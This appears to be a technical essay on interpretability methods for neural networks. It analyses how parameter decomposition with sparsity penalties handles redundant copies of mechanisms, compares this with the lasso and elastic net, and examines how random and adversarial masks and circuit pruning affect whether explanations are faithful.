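Two copies at half strength contribute as many points as one at full strength, so suppose the reconstruction is good enough when the two scores add up to 1. The penalty is then 1 if one copy gets all the credit, and 2 × 0.5ᵖ, or 2^(1−p), if each copy gets half.

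| Exponent p | One copy at 1 | Two copies at 0.5 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sharing |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 | One copy |

In the full example, with s = 8 and λ = 0.001, the lowest-loss solution at p = 2 gives each copy a score of about 0.56, for a total loss of 0.00076. Crediting one copy fully and the other not at all would give a loss of 0.00133. At p = 0.4, the shared solution has a loss of 0.00172, and crediting only one copy gives a lower loss.

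A small difference between the copies can grow because of the penalty's slope, pgᵖ⁻¹, which measures how strongly the penalty pushes a score g down. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the slopes at p = 2 are 1.2 and 0.8, so the larger score falls faster and the gap narrows. At p = 0.4, the slopes are 0.54 and 0.69, so the smaller score falls faster and the gap widens until one copy has no credit left.

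In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues lower p linearly from 2.0 to 0.4, so it passes 1 at step 250,000 of 400,000. Before that step, the penalty is lower when copies share credit, and afterwards it is lower when the credit is concentrated on one. If a network has two equal copies, a decomposition taken before that step should therefore give both partial scores, and the finished decomposition should credit only one. This is an inference from the penalty, as Bushnaq and colleagues don't track a known pair of copies through training. They do report that the number of credited subcomponents starts high and falls steadily as p decreases, but that would also happen in a network without copies.

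A low exponent does not guarantee that the second copy gets a score of exactly zero. At p = 0.4, with s = 8 and λ just below 0.0005, the optimal solution gives one copy full credit and the other a score of about 0.2. Because partial credit is possible, λ must reach about 0.0005, rather than 0.00033, to remove the second copy completely.

The early phase uses a penalty with p above 1, which would normally be a poor way to get short lists because splitting a subcomponent into many small parts could lower the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why this doesn't happen to a subcomponent that the network needs. If training split it in two, the output would still need both halves at full strength, so both would have scores near 1 and the total penalty would rise. Redundant copies are different because the output does not need both at full strength. Their scores can fall to a half each, and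 later one of them can fall to zero.

### The same problem in regression

A version of this problem occurs in linear regression, where a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs called predictors. The lasso adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, λΣ|β|, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a short list of predictors. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, discuss using the lasso to find genes related to a disease. Genes in the same biological pathway tend to have highly correlated activity. A researcher would want the whole group, but the lasso tends to select one gene and leave out the rest.

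Two identical predictors are the extreme case. If they need a combined weight of 1, the lasso penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0, for 0.5 and 0.5, and for every other split, so the loss has no unique minimum. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights to the lasso penalty. This added penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. The elastic net still sets some weights to zero, but it gives identical predictors identical weights.

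Predictors that are merely similar get similar weights. If two predictors have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the data being predicted, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the coefficient of the squared penalty. With λ₂ = 1, the limit is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.014 at 0.9999. The lasso has no such limit, and its two weights can stay far apart even as the correlation approaches 1. The proof is for what they call the naive elastic net; the final version only multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

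The exponent p in the VPD penalty works much like the exponent in these regression penalties. At p = 2, the penalty has the form of ridge regression, which penalises only squared weights. At p = 1, it has the form of the lasso, and below 1 it concentrates credit more strongly than the lasso. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review of these methods, notes that penalties with an exponent between 1 and 2 also keep correlated predictors together but do not produce sparse solutions. Decomposition methods face the same difficulty, because an exponent low enough to give a short list of components no longer favours keeping the copies together.

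Unlike the lasso, a parameter decomposition can't compensate for a dropped copy by enlarging the other. When the lasso drops one of two identical predictors, the other's weight can double, so the prediction does not change. In a parameter decomposition, the surviving copy's mask can't exceed 1, and the subcomponents and Δ must still add up to the original weights, so dropping a copy always removes its s points from the lead. This has little effect on the output only if the output is saturated or the copy was already weak.

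A parameter decomposition could add a squared term to its penalty, as the elastic net does in regression. If that term were large enough to outweigh the low exponent's tendency to concentrate credit on one copy, redundant copies would share credit, while subcomponents that the network needs would still have scores near 1. A pair of half-credited subcomponents would then be a sign of possible redundancy. This prediction follows from the arithmetic above, not from an experiment, and the squared term would also have to avoid making the lists much longer.

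### Which copy keeps the credit

If the copies are unequal, the decomposition should credit the stronger one. Suppose A adds 8 points and B adds 6. Keeping only A adds 0.00033 nats of reconstruction error, while keeping only B adds 0.0025. The difference is larger than a typical sparsity penalty, so a well-trained decomposition should credit A. But if A adds 14 points and B adds 12, keeping either one alone adds less than 0.00001 nats, so reconstruction error hardly distinguishes the two options.

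The choice can then depend on how many subcomponents each copy needs. A copy usually needs more than one, because each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix. A copy in an attention head needs one from each of the query, key, value and output matrices, while a copy in an MLP layer can work with one from each of two matrices. If every subcomponent adds λ to the penalty, the attention copy adds 4λ and the MLP copy adds 2λ. A subcomponent that the network already needs for something else at the same position adds nothing further, so a copy that shares subcomponents with other credited mechanisms adds less. The penalty can therefore favour a weaker copy with fewer separate subcomponents over a stronger one.

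When copies are equal in all these respects, which one gets credited depends on chance differences in training. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) reports that small changes in the data change which of several highly correlated predictors the lasso selects. In a parameter decomposition, the random starting values of the subcomponents could similarly change which copy is credited, especially once p falls below 1 and small differences begin to grow.

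Some evidence suggests that VPD's results vary with the starting values. Vigouroux and Sharkey report the results of decomposing the four-layer model again from a different random start and matching each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity is 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions, where identical directions would score 1. Some of this difference could arise because the runs credit different copies, but they list several other causes, such as a mechanism that spans several dimensions and can be split into rank-one pieces in many equally good ways. The figures do not show how much each cause contributes.

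VPD's frequency penalty adds another possibility, which is that credit goes to different copies on different inputs. This penalty raises the charge for a subcomponent the more often it gets credit. If a subcomponent has full credit at n positions in a batch of text, Bushnaq and colleagues' formula and coefficients give an average charge per position of

0.0002 + 0.0001 × log₂(1 + n).

A batch contains 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. The penalty on a subcomponent is 0.0003 if it is credited at one position, and 0.0012 per position if it is credited at 1,023. Under the worked example's thresholds, both copies of a mechanism with s = 8 could keep their credit if they were used once per batch, but not if they were used a thousand times. Common mechanisms are therefore more likely than rare ones to have a copy dropped.

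Suppose that either of two copies could serve about 1,000 positions. If A has the credit at all of them, the penalty is about 0.0012 per position. If A has it at half of them and B at the other half, the penalty is about 0.0011 per position, because halving n reduces the logarithm by 1. Alternating lowers the penalty by only 0.0001 per position, so it reduces the total loss only if the weaker copy reconstructs its half of the positions almost as well as the stronger copy would, with an extra error below 0.0002 nats. In the two-token example, the extra error is certain to be that small only if both copies add at least about 8.5 points.

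This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has shown that it happens in a trained decomposition. The causal importance network would also have to learn a rule for dividing up the positions. If it did, both copies would appear in the decomposition, which is better than losing one entirely. But they would look like two specialised mechanisms, each active in its own set of contexts, even though both are active in all of those contexts in the network. A researcher who checked only one input would still find a single copy.

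### The trade-off measured in a language model

The VPD decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model is the best available measurement of how many subcomponents a short list needs. At an average position, it credits 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, or 2.1 per cent. Layer 1 (counting from 0) needs the fewest, 19, and the last layer needs the most, 92.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with several kinds of masks and measured its cross-entropy, the average next-token prediction loss in nats. They also compared each result with the original model's training history to see how much of the training compute was needed to reach the same loss. All the masked versions leave out Δ.

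| Weights used | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every score above 0 rounded up to 1, the rest off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Scores above 0.5 rounded up to 1, the rest off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

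Leaving out Δ adds only 0.01 nats to the loss, so the subcomponents together contain nearly everything the intact model uses. Using the causal importances as masks adds 0.28 nats, which is substantial given that the original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after less than a tenth of its training. Part of this increase comes from partial scores, since rounding every non-zero score up to 1 lowers the loss to 2.94.

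These numbers measure the combined effect of everything the list leaves out, and we cannot tell from them whether that includes redundant copies. In the worked example with s = 8, dropping a copy raises the reconstruction error by 0.00033 nats. Even if that happened at every position in every text, the average error would rise by only that amount, which is too small to show up in a cross-entropy given to two decimal places.

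Bushnaq and colleagues argue that leaving out circuits that contribute only slight noise on a given input makes the description much shorter while preserving its predictions in almost every case that matters. This argument is weaker for redundant copies, because deleting a credited mechanism is one of the main uses they propose for a decomposition. In the example with s = 8, a reader given a list containing only A would predict that deleting A leaves the network guessing, with a 50 per cent probability on the right answer. The actual probability would still be 99.97 per cent.

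Their advice on choosing the penalty does not address copies either. They recommend leaving the schedule for p alone and adjusting the coefficient to avoid both poor reconstruction and overlong lists. They recommend watching the reconstruction error under adversarial masks and the number of credited subcomponents per position most closely. They suggest starting the frequency coefficient at about half the importance coefficient. Raising the frequency coefficient may require lowering the importance coefficient, because both shorten the lists.

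In the earlier toy experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues found that when the penalty coefficient was too small, many subcomponents were credited for a single input feature. When it was too large, the scores of necessary subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction got worse. A researcher who follows this advice will tend to treat extra credited subcomponents as a reason to raise the coefficient. But some of them might be second copies, and the two recommended measurements would not distinguish those from unnecessary subcomponents.

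To compare the worked example with VPD's actual settings, we need to put the penalty for each subcomponent on the same scale as the reconstruction error. VPD's two reconstruction terms have a total weight of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues report a combined importance and frequency penalty of 1,102 at the end of training, which they multiply by 0.0002. Dividing the result, 0.22, by the 205 credited subcomponents gives an average penalty of about 0.0011 nats each. With that penalty, the second of two equal copies should lose its credit once each copy adds about 7 points, enough for the first alone to make the right answer about 99.9 per cent likely. If each copy needs four subcomponents, the threshold falls to about 5.4 points, or 99.6 per cent.

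Vigouroux and Sharkey used different settings and no frequency penalty. For completing the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they lowered the coefficient from 0.004 to 0.001 while p fell from 2.0 to 1.0. For a decomposition restricted to CSS, the language that styles web pages, they lowered it from 0.003 to 0.0003 while p fell from 2.0 to 0.4. They doubled these coefficients on general text outside the chosen task.

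Their reconstruction terms also have larger weights. The weights of the two terms that depend on the scores add up to 1.5 in the Python runs and 2 in the CSS run, so the final penalty strengths on the example's scale are about 0.0007 and 0.00015. The Python value is above 0.00033, the level at which a second copy with s = 8 loses full credit, and the CSS value is below it. But the Python runs end at p = 1, where copies can still share credit without increasing the penalty, so the stronger penalty there does not necessarily leave a copy with no credit.

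These comparisons give an order of magnitude at best. In both papers, each training step masks only a random selection of the weight matrices. Dropping a copy adds nothing to the loss on steps that leave its matrix intact, which roughly halves the average increase in VPD. Real predictions also involve tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of two.

Most predictions in ordinary text are also far from certain. A cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7 per cent for the token that comes next. The final softmax should therefore saturate only where the model is nearly sure of the next token, such as at the end of a memorised phrase, whereas attention heads can saturate at any position.

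## What goes wrong when reconstruction error is the only test?

A researcher who checks only the reconstruction error will not notice that a decomposition has dropped one of two strong copies. More generally, many different sets of components can reproduce a network's output, and some of them have nothing to do with how the network computes it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore regard good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

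### Perfect reconstruction from invented components

Their counterexample is a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. For every input x, a researcher invents a component θₓ whose weights alone make the network give the right output on x. θₓ has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A final component, which has a causal importance of 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights.

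This decomposition explains nothing about how the network works, and anyone could build it without looking inside the network. It also has no component for an input outside the training data. Yet it does very well on most of the measures described so far. Nothing is left over for Δ, the reconstruction error is zero on every training input, and each input needs only one component. The frequency penalty also stays low, because no component has credit on more than one input.

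The smallest example of this problem is a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by 3. Suppose the training data contain two inputs, and the decomposition has two invented components, A and B, each with a weight of 3, and a leftover component C with a weight of −3. A alone gives the right output on the first input, B alone gives the right output on the second, and the three weights add up to 3. But B and C supposedly don't matter on the first input, and adding B to A there gives a weight of 6, while adding C to A gives 0. Requiring the output to stay the same under every permitted combination of masks rules this decomposition out.

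The requirement also matters for combining explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues want to explain single inputs first and then merge those explanations into an account of the whole network. This works only if the components that explain one input can stay switched on without making the output wrong on another. A and B don't meet this condition, because switching both on doubles the output on both inputs.

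### A sufficient set need not be the set in use

A set of components is sufficient if it reproduces the output while all other components are off. Sufficiency does not establish which components determine the output in the intact network.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, whose output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. For inputs between 0 and 1, each unit equals x, and so does the output. Removing any single unit changes the output, but removing v₁ and v₂ together does not. The paper uses this network to prove that some algorithms for finding circuits (sets of components that carry out a task) can fail to reach a minimal one.

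The same network shows how different two sufficient sets can be.

| Units kept | Output for x between 0 and 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | x | −1 |
| v₃ only | x | −1 |
| v₁ only | x | 0 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 2x | −1 |

On inputs between 0 and 1, v₁ alone and v₃ alone both reproduce the output exactly, so reconstruction error gives no basis for choosing between them, even though they share no units. At −1 their outputs differ, and only v₃'s is correct. Neither explanation would lead a researcher to expect ablating v₂ to double the output.

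*ApproxBrain* (2026) searches for sufficient circuits in simulations based on maps of nervous-system wiring. Because sufficient circuits are generally not unique, it rejects overlap with a single reference circuit as the main measure of success.

A high score doesn't even show that a circuit is specific to the task used to find it. *GKnow* (2026) looked for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 per cent of a model's performance on several gender-related tasks, using Llama and Olmo models with seven or eight billion parameters. The circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the pronoun task's own circuit did.

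*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates four measurements for this reason: the KL divergence from the original output, the accuracy of the circuit alone, the accuracy of the network without the circuit, and the circuit's share of all connections. Its results also depend on what counts as outside the circuit. The stricter evaluation replaces the signal on every unselected connection. The looser one leaves all of a component's connections intact if the circuit includes at least one of them, so information can reach the output by routes outside the circuit.

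### Pruning a decomposition to one prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the difference between the components that are sufficient for a prediction and those the model uses, working with their 67-million-parameter model. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The decomposition credits hundreds of subcomponents on a typical prompt because it has to reproduce the model's predictions at every position. The researchers wanted only the subcomponents that matter for predicting "her".

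The researchers froze the subcomponents and readjusted the causal importances for this one prompt, starting from the scores the decomposition had already assigned. Only subcomponents that already had credit on the prompt could keep it. The new loss rewarded a high probability for "her" and penalised each credited subcomponent. They ran this pruning with three choices of mask: the importances, which turn off everything without credit; stochastic masks; and stochastic and adversarial masks together. They then tested the resulting sets of subcomponents.

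| Masks used in pruning | Subcomponents kept | "her", importances as masks | "her", stochastic masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two short pathways. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", through the MLP in layer 0 and the attention in layer 3. The other two, in the MLP of layer 2, respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. This tidy explanation passes two of the three tests in the table.

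The six subcomponents stay at full strength under adversarial masks, so the probability of "her" would stay roughly the same if the other subcomponents did not matter. Instead it ranges from 0.969 to almost zero, so at least some of the others do matter. Stochastic masks did not reveal this, whether they were used to test the six or to choose the 14.

None of the six subcomponents comes from a query or key matrix. With those matrices off, every position gets an attention score of zero, so the layer 3 heads divide their attention equally among "The", "princess" and "lost", unless the model adds constants to its queries and keys. In the intact model, query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token direct attention to the previous word. The six therefore seem to reproduce the answer with an attention pattern that the model does not use, though the paper does not discuss this.

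The companion prompt "The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The original probability of "his" was 0.512. Pruning with importances as masks again kept six subcomponents, which were enough to predict "his" but were not robust to adversarial masks. Pruning with adversarial masks kept 160. With these, the probability of "his" was 1.000 using importances as masks, 0.998 using stochastic masks and 0.383 using adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents kept for the princess prompt, 95 were also kept at the same position for the prince prompt.

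When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. If so, a full explanation of "his" should include the fact that the model detected nothing female, which a list of the components that produce "his" leaves out.

### Why a pruned set can beat the original network

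Under non-adversarial masks, every pruned princess set with a reported score gave "her" a higher probability than the intact model did. The task was to explain a probability of 0.586, so an explanation also has to include whatever keeps the probability from being higher.

In a made-up example, "her" and "his" are the only candidates. One component adds 3 points to "her", another adds 6 points to "his", and a third, the brake, takes 4 points off "his". In the intact network, "her" leads by 1 point and has a probability of 73 per cent.

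| Credited components | Everything else off | Everything else on | Worst permitted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for "her" | 95% | 73% | 5% |
| Support for "her", and the brake | 99.9% | 73% | 73% |

If only the support for "her" has credit, the worst masks keep the support for "his" and remove the component that suppresses it. Crediting that component as well prevents this. The support for "his" never needs credit, because the pruning loss falls as the probability of "her" rises, and removing support for "his" can only raise that probability. In GPT-2 small, this kind of pruning would tend to drop the two heads that lower the correct name's score.

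This matches the princess results. The longer list scores even higher than the short one when everything else is off, but only the longer list still works under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the near-perfect scores of sets pruned without adversarial masks as further evidence that those sets are unfaithful. Their own set of 150 also reaches 1.000, so the same warning applies to it, and it probably leaves out much of what favours other words. Only the adversarial test distinguishes it from the smaller sets.

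These experiments also used a looser target than a full decomposition's reconstruction error, which compares all the output probabilities. Raising the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats, whatever happens to the other words, and raising it to 1.000 implies at least 2.4 nats, allowing for rounding. Pruning against all the probabilities would have penalised both increases. Bushnaq and colleagues describe that option, but the sets discussed here were optimised for one word. The failure of the six is therefore direct evidence about explanations of a single answer, but weaker evidence about explanations that must match the whole distribution.

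There is other evidence for testing across the whole distribution of masks. Using the full decomposition's causal importances as masks raises cross-entropy by 0.28 nats. The researchers could have closed nearly all of that gap by adding this measurement to the training loss, which they say is trivial in practice. They left it out because the improvement would not mean that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. Training could find subcomponents that give the right output at that one setting of the masks, as the lookup table does, so the measurement is a useful check only if nothing optimises for it.

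Their comparison with transcoders shows the same problem in another method. A per-layer transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider layer in which only a few units are active on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the model's final output, with each one reading the original model's activations. In that setting, replacing all four MLP layers raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 nats. Transcoders trained the same way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each one instead read activations altered by the earlier replacements. The VPD decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both settings, so a researcher who measured only the first setting would have chosen the transcoders.

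### A layer that looks dispensable

A reconstruction test can also make components look redundant when they are not. For example, in the prompt "< u , v >", the original model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with probability 0.547. Pruning with importances as masks kept 14 subcomponents, which predict the bracket correctly but fail completely under adversarial masks. Pruning with adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents.

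The researchers then ablated the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v" and compared the effect in three settings.

| Where they made the ablation | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| The 158 subcomponents, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| The 158 subcomponents, importances as masks | about 1.000 |

In the original model, the ablation destroys the prediction so completely that the end-of-text marker becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.056. With importances as masks, the ablation makes no visible difference, even though the researchers had pruned the set of 158 using adversarial masks. Choosing the set carefully is therefore not enough if the researcher then tests it with everything else off.

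Layer 2 also carries information about the open bracket, but it cannot take over from layer 1. In the original model, ablating the layer 2 attention output subcomponents at "v" also cuts the probability of the closing bracket, from 0.547 to 0.02. If the two layers were real copies, the model would still predict the bracket after losing either one. The last row alone could suggest that they are copies, probably because of saturation. With most of its rivals off, the closing bracket has such a large lead that losing layer 1 barely changes its probability.

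### What the gap between 6 and 150 measures

The experiments do not support reading the roughly 144 subcomponents missing from the smaller princess set as hidden copies of the six. Bushnaq and colleagues say the six fail because they do not suppress pathways that would predict other words. The example with the brake reproduces the whole pattern without any redundancy. A true backup might even be missing from both sets, because ablating it does no harm while the credited copy stays on.

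Where the reported numbers allow a check for redundancy, they are evidence against it. Two MLP subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, contribute most directly to the closing bracket, and both appear in both bracket sets. Ablating one in the original model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.243, ablating the other lowers it to 0.158, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which compare the bracket with all other tokens combined, the separate losses are 1.3 and 1.9, and the joint loss is 3.2, about their sum. If the two subcomponents were redundant, the joint loss would be much larger than that sum.

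The number 150 is also an imprecise count of what the model uses. The researchers argue that each of the 150 probably plays some role, since the pruning would otherwise have removed it, but this assumes that the pruning found the shortest adequate list. The two pruning methods also used different sparsity penalties. For the princess, the penalty was 1.0 with importances as masks and 0.09 with adversarial masks, which by itself would make the first list shorter. For the bracket, the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, and the lists still had 14 and 158 entries, so the penalty is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

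The larger set may also be too small. The adversarial search that produced the 0.443 figure took only four steps. For the full decomposition, the reconstruction error was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and 25 nats after 160, so a longer search might well find a large error for the set of 150 too.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the problem affects any method that selects a small part of a large network without using adversarial masks, including much of the published work on circuits. Their argument is general, but their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model.

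There is a reasonable case for the small sets, which are short enough to read and not arbitrary in the way the lookup table is. The six princess subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest links in the two main pathways of the larger set. Ablating just one of them, in the layer 3 attention output, changes the original model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The six give a good answer to a researcher who wants to know where the model gets the gender of the pronoun, whereas the larger set of 150 is hard to use for this. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to interpret the larger set in full.

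The six also work on a prompt that wasn't used to choose them. With only those six on, the model predicts "her" in "The lady lost her crown" with a probability of 0.895. Under stochastic masks, that probability falls to 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the princess prompt. So the six are enough to predict "her" on the lady prompt when the rest of the model is off, but the rest is never off in normal use.

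## Do random or adversarial ablations bring the missing copy back?

Adversarial masks reveal a missing copy only when every copy is missing, although they did show that the six "princess" subcomponents were an incomplete account of the prediction. Training against the worst permitted masks ensures that at least one copy of a needed mechanism gets credit, but gives no reason to credit another.

### Random masks can miss every copy

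Suppose a network has n copies of a mechanism, and the output stays intact as long as the copies' masks add up to at least 1. One copy at full strength is enough, and so are two at half strength. This calculation and its variations below do not come from any of the papers.

If no copy has credit, random masking draws each copy's mask uniformly between 0 and 1, and the output fails when the masks add up to less than 1. With two copies, this happens in half of all draws, because the failing pairs fill a triangle that covers half of the unit square. With three copies, the failing draws fill a corner of the unit cube with a sixth of its volume, and with n copies they fill 1/n! of the space.

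The third column of the table is based on an assumed loss of 0.693 nats per failure, which is the loss from guessing between two tokens. The last column uses the earlier softmax example, where each copy adds 8 points multiplied by its mask, and the average error is roughly 1/8ⁿ.

| Copies, none credited | Chance of failure | Average error, all-or-nothing output | Average error, softmax with s = 8 |
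|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.12 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 0.029 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 1/40,320 | 0.00002 | below 0.0000001 |

Crediting one copy removes this error and adds λ to the loss. If λ is 0.001 and the output is all-or-nothing, crediting a copy lowers the loss when there are four copies but not when there are eight. In the softmax example, the decomposition can leave out every copy when there are only four, because masks that add up to only a half still give the right token a probability of 98 per cent. The list would then contain nothing that produces the answer, yet the average error would still be small.

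A perfect fit would rule this out, since one failure in 40,320 is still an error. Bushnaq and colleagues make the general point that random masks would be enough with unlimited draws and perfect reconstruction. If some error remains, the average can be low even when the worst case is very bad.

Real copies often span several subcomponents, which makes random masks more effective. If a copy needs one subcomponent in a value matrix and another in an output matrix, its strength is the product of their two masks. For two such copies, the chance of failure rises from 50 to 93 per cent. Copies in the Δ of a single matrix share one mask, which changes the probability that n of them fail from 1/n! to 1/n.

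### Worst-case masks secure one copy

If no copy has credit, an adversarial search can set all n masks to 0, and the output fails completely. Crediting one copy, A, prevents this because A's mask is then fixed at 1, and the masks on the other copies cannot bring the total below 1. The worst-case error is zero, the same as if every copy had credit. Each further credit would only add λ to the loss, so the solution with the lowest loss credits exactly one copy.

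A more powerful search would not change this, because there is no failure to find. A list containing only A or only B meets VPD's standard of mechanistic faithfulness, because every set of components that includes the listed one is sufficient.

With a softmax, leaving B uncredited always adds some reconstruction error. The next table gives that error when A is already credited.

| Points per copy (s) | Average over random masks on B | Worst mask on B |
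|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 0.00033 |

The worst mask switches B off, which gives the same thresholds as the worked example in the section on the sparsity penalty. Random masks usually leave B partly on, so they understate the error from removing it. At λ = 0.01 and s = 4, a decomposition trained only on random masks would drop B, while one trained only on worst-case masks would keep it. Adversarial training can therefore keep B when the two copies only partly overlap. For strong copies, the error stays below the penalty under both kinds of mask, so B is still dropped.

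Worst-case masks can also affect whether a decomposition credits a primary component, A, or its backup, B. Suppose B starts to work only when A falls below 30 per cent of its normal strength. If only B is credited, the search for the worst mask can hold A at 30 per cent, where A is too weak and B is still inactive. Crediting A instead avoids this failure, and the list of components then omits B.

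This all assumes that the search finds the worst masks, but VPD's search follows gradients and may not find them. With a learning rate of 0.01 and three updates per training step, a mask takes about 33 steps to move from 1 to 0 if every update lowers it. The text at each place in the batch changes at every step, so the updates may not consistently lower the mask of a rarely used mechanism. The search also starts where the gradient is close to zero if the masks on several copies have to fall together before the output changes much. Even A is therefore less certain to get credit in practice than in the calculation.

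Bushnaq and colleagues compared training with and without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same. Without it, an adversarial search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. The adversarial loss helped most when the r values were small, meaning that the uncredited subcomponents were nearly off. A decomposition that had missed every copy of something would fail at these values, but uniform draws rarely reach them. The chance that four given r values all fall below 0.1 is one in 10,000. However, the same result would follow if the decomposition had missed many small contributions that were not copies of anything, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

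Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method lets the search control the mask on Δ as well. This forces one copy out of Δ if the chosen inputs need the mechanism, but any other copy can stay there. Their Python runs used only random masks for the first 80 per cent of training, then added the adversarial loss. They say nobody has yet addressed the problem for full decompositions either.

### Cancelling pairs and counterweights

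Adversarial masks work much better on a cancelling pair, where Bushnaq and colleagues want both components to have credit. Suppose A adds 8 points to a token's score and B subtracts 8. If neither has credit, the search can keep A and remove B, which shifts the score by 8 points. If only one has credit, the search can still remove the other and shift the score by the same amount, so both need credit.

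Random masks also detect this pair, as long as the output is not saturated. The score shifts by 8 times the difference between the two masks, or 2.7 points on average. Switching off every component that received no credit still does not detect the pair.

| Masks used in training | Credited out of several copies | Credited out of a cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everything uncredited off | One | Neither |
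| Random | One, or none if there are many | Both |
| Worst permitted | One | Both |

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt circuits found without adversarial masks. The results in the table are concrete reasons for that doubt, but no row shows more than one strong copy getting credit.

A pair with no net effect adds 2λ to the penalty, while a pair that does the same job twice adds λ. This is strange if one takes the number of components listed as a measure of how much machinery is at work. Part of the penalty on cancelling pairs may come from how VPD splits up the network. It trains rank-one subcomponents and groups them into larger components afterwards, so the search can separate two subcomponents that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test stricter than necessary and say they do not know whether it causes substantial problems.

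B can return to the list of credited components if another component lowers the right token's lead. Suppose A and B each add 16 points to that lead and an uncredited component C subtracts 12, so the intact lead is 20 points. If only A is credited, the worst masks remove B and leave C on, which cuts the lead to 4 points.

| What happens to C when B is off | Lead | Probability of the right token | Reconstruction error |
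|---|---|---|---|
| C is off too | 16 | 99.99999% | below 0.000001 |
| C still subtracts 12 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| C falls in proportion, to 6 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

If C keeps subtracting 12 points, crediting B removes an error of 0.018 nats, far more than the penalty of 0.001. Crediting C would not help, because C does its damage when it is on. The finished list therefore contains A and B but not C. A researcher who ran only the listed components would find that either A or B is enough on its own, and would see no reason for the other.

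This is consistent with the proof, because A and B are not full copies while C stays on. Removing B from the intact network also leaves a lead of 4 points. One of the masks available to the search removes only B, so if that ablation adds more error than the penalty for listing B, an effective search will force B onto the list.

If C responds to the signal from A and B, it subtracts less once B is removed, so leaving B out no longer causes the error that would push a decomposition to credit it. Most of the counterweights measured in real models respond this way. A decomposition would then tend to drop B, though if the counterweight adjusts only partly, the remaining error could still be large enough to keep B in.

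### How robust is the published decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the 67-million-parameter model's decomposition by running the search for longer and longer. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked network is therefore much worse than uniform guessing and must be giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the original model. The search reaches this divergence without removing any subcomponent that has full credit.

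The decomposition did considerably better on the kinds of masks used to train it. At the end of training, the error was 0.24 nats under random masks and 0.57 under the adversarial masks carried over from batch to batch. These figures are not strictly comparable with the table, because each training step masks only some of the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues start a fresh adversarial search for each evaluation batch, because the training adversary could get stuck in a poor solution and make the adversarial loss misleadingly low.

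They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160. They believe much higher robustness is achievable and call their search method relatively primitive. They suggest improving it, for example, by concentrating the search on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch.

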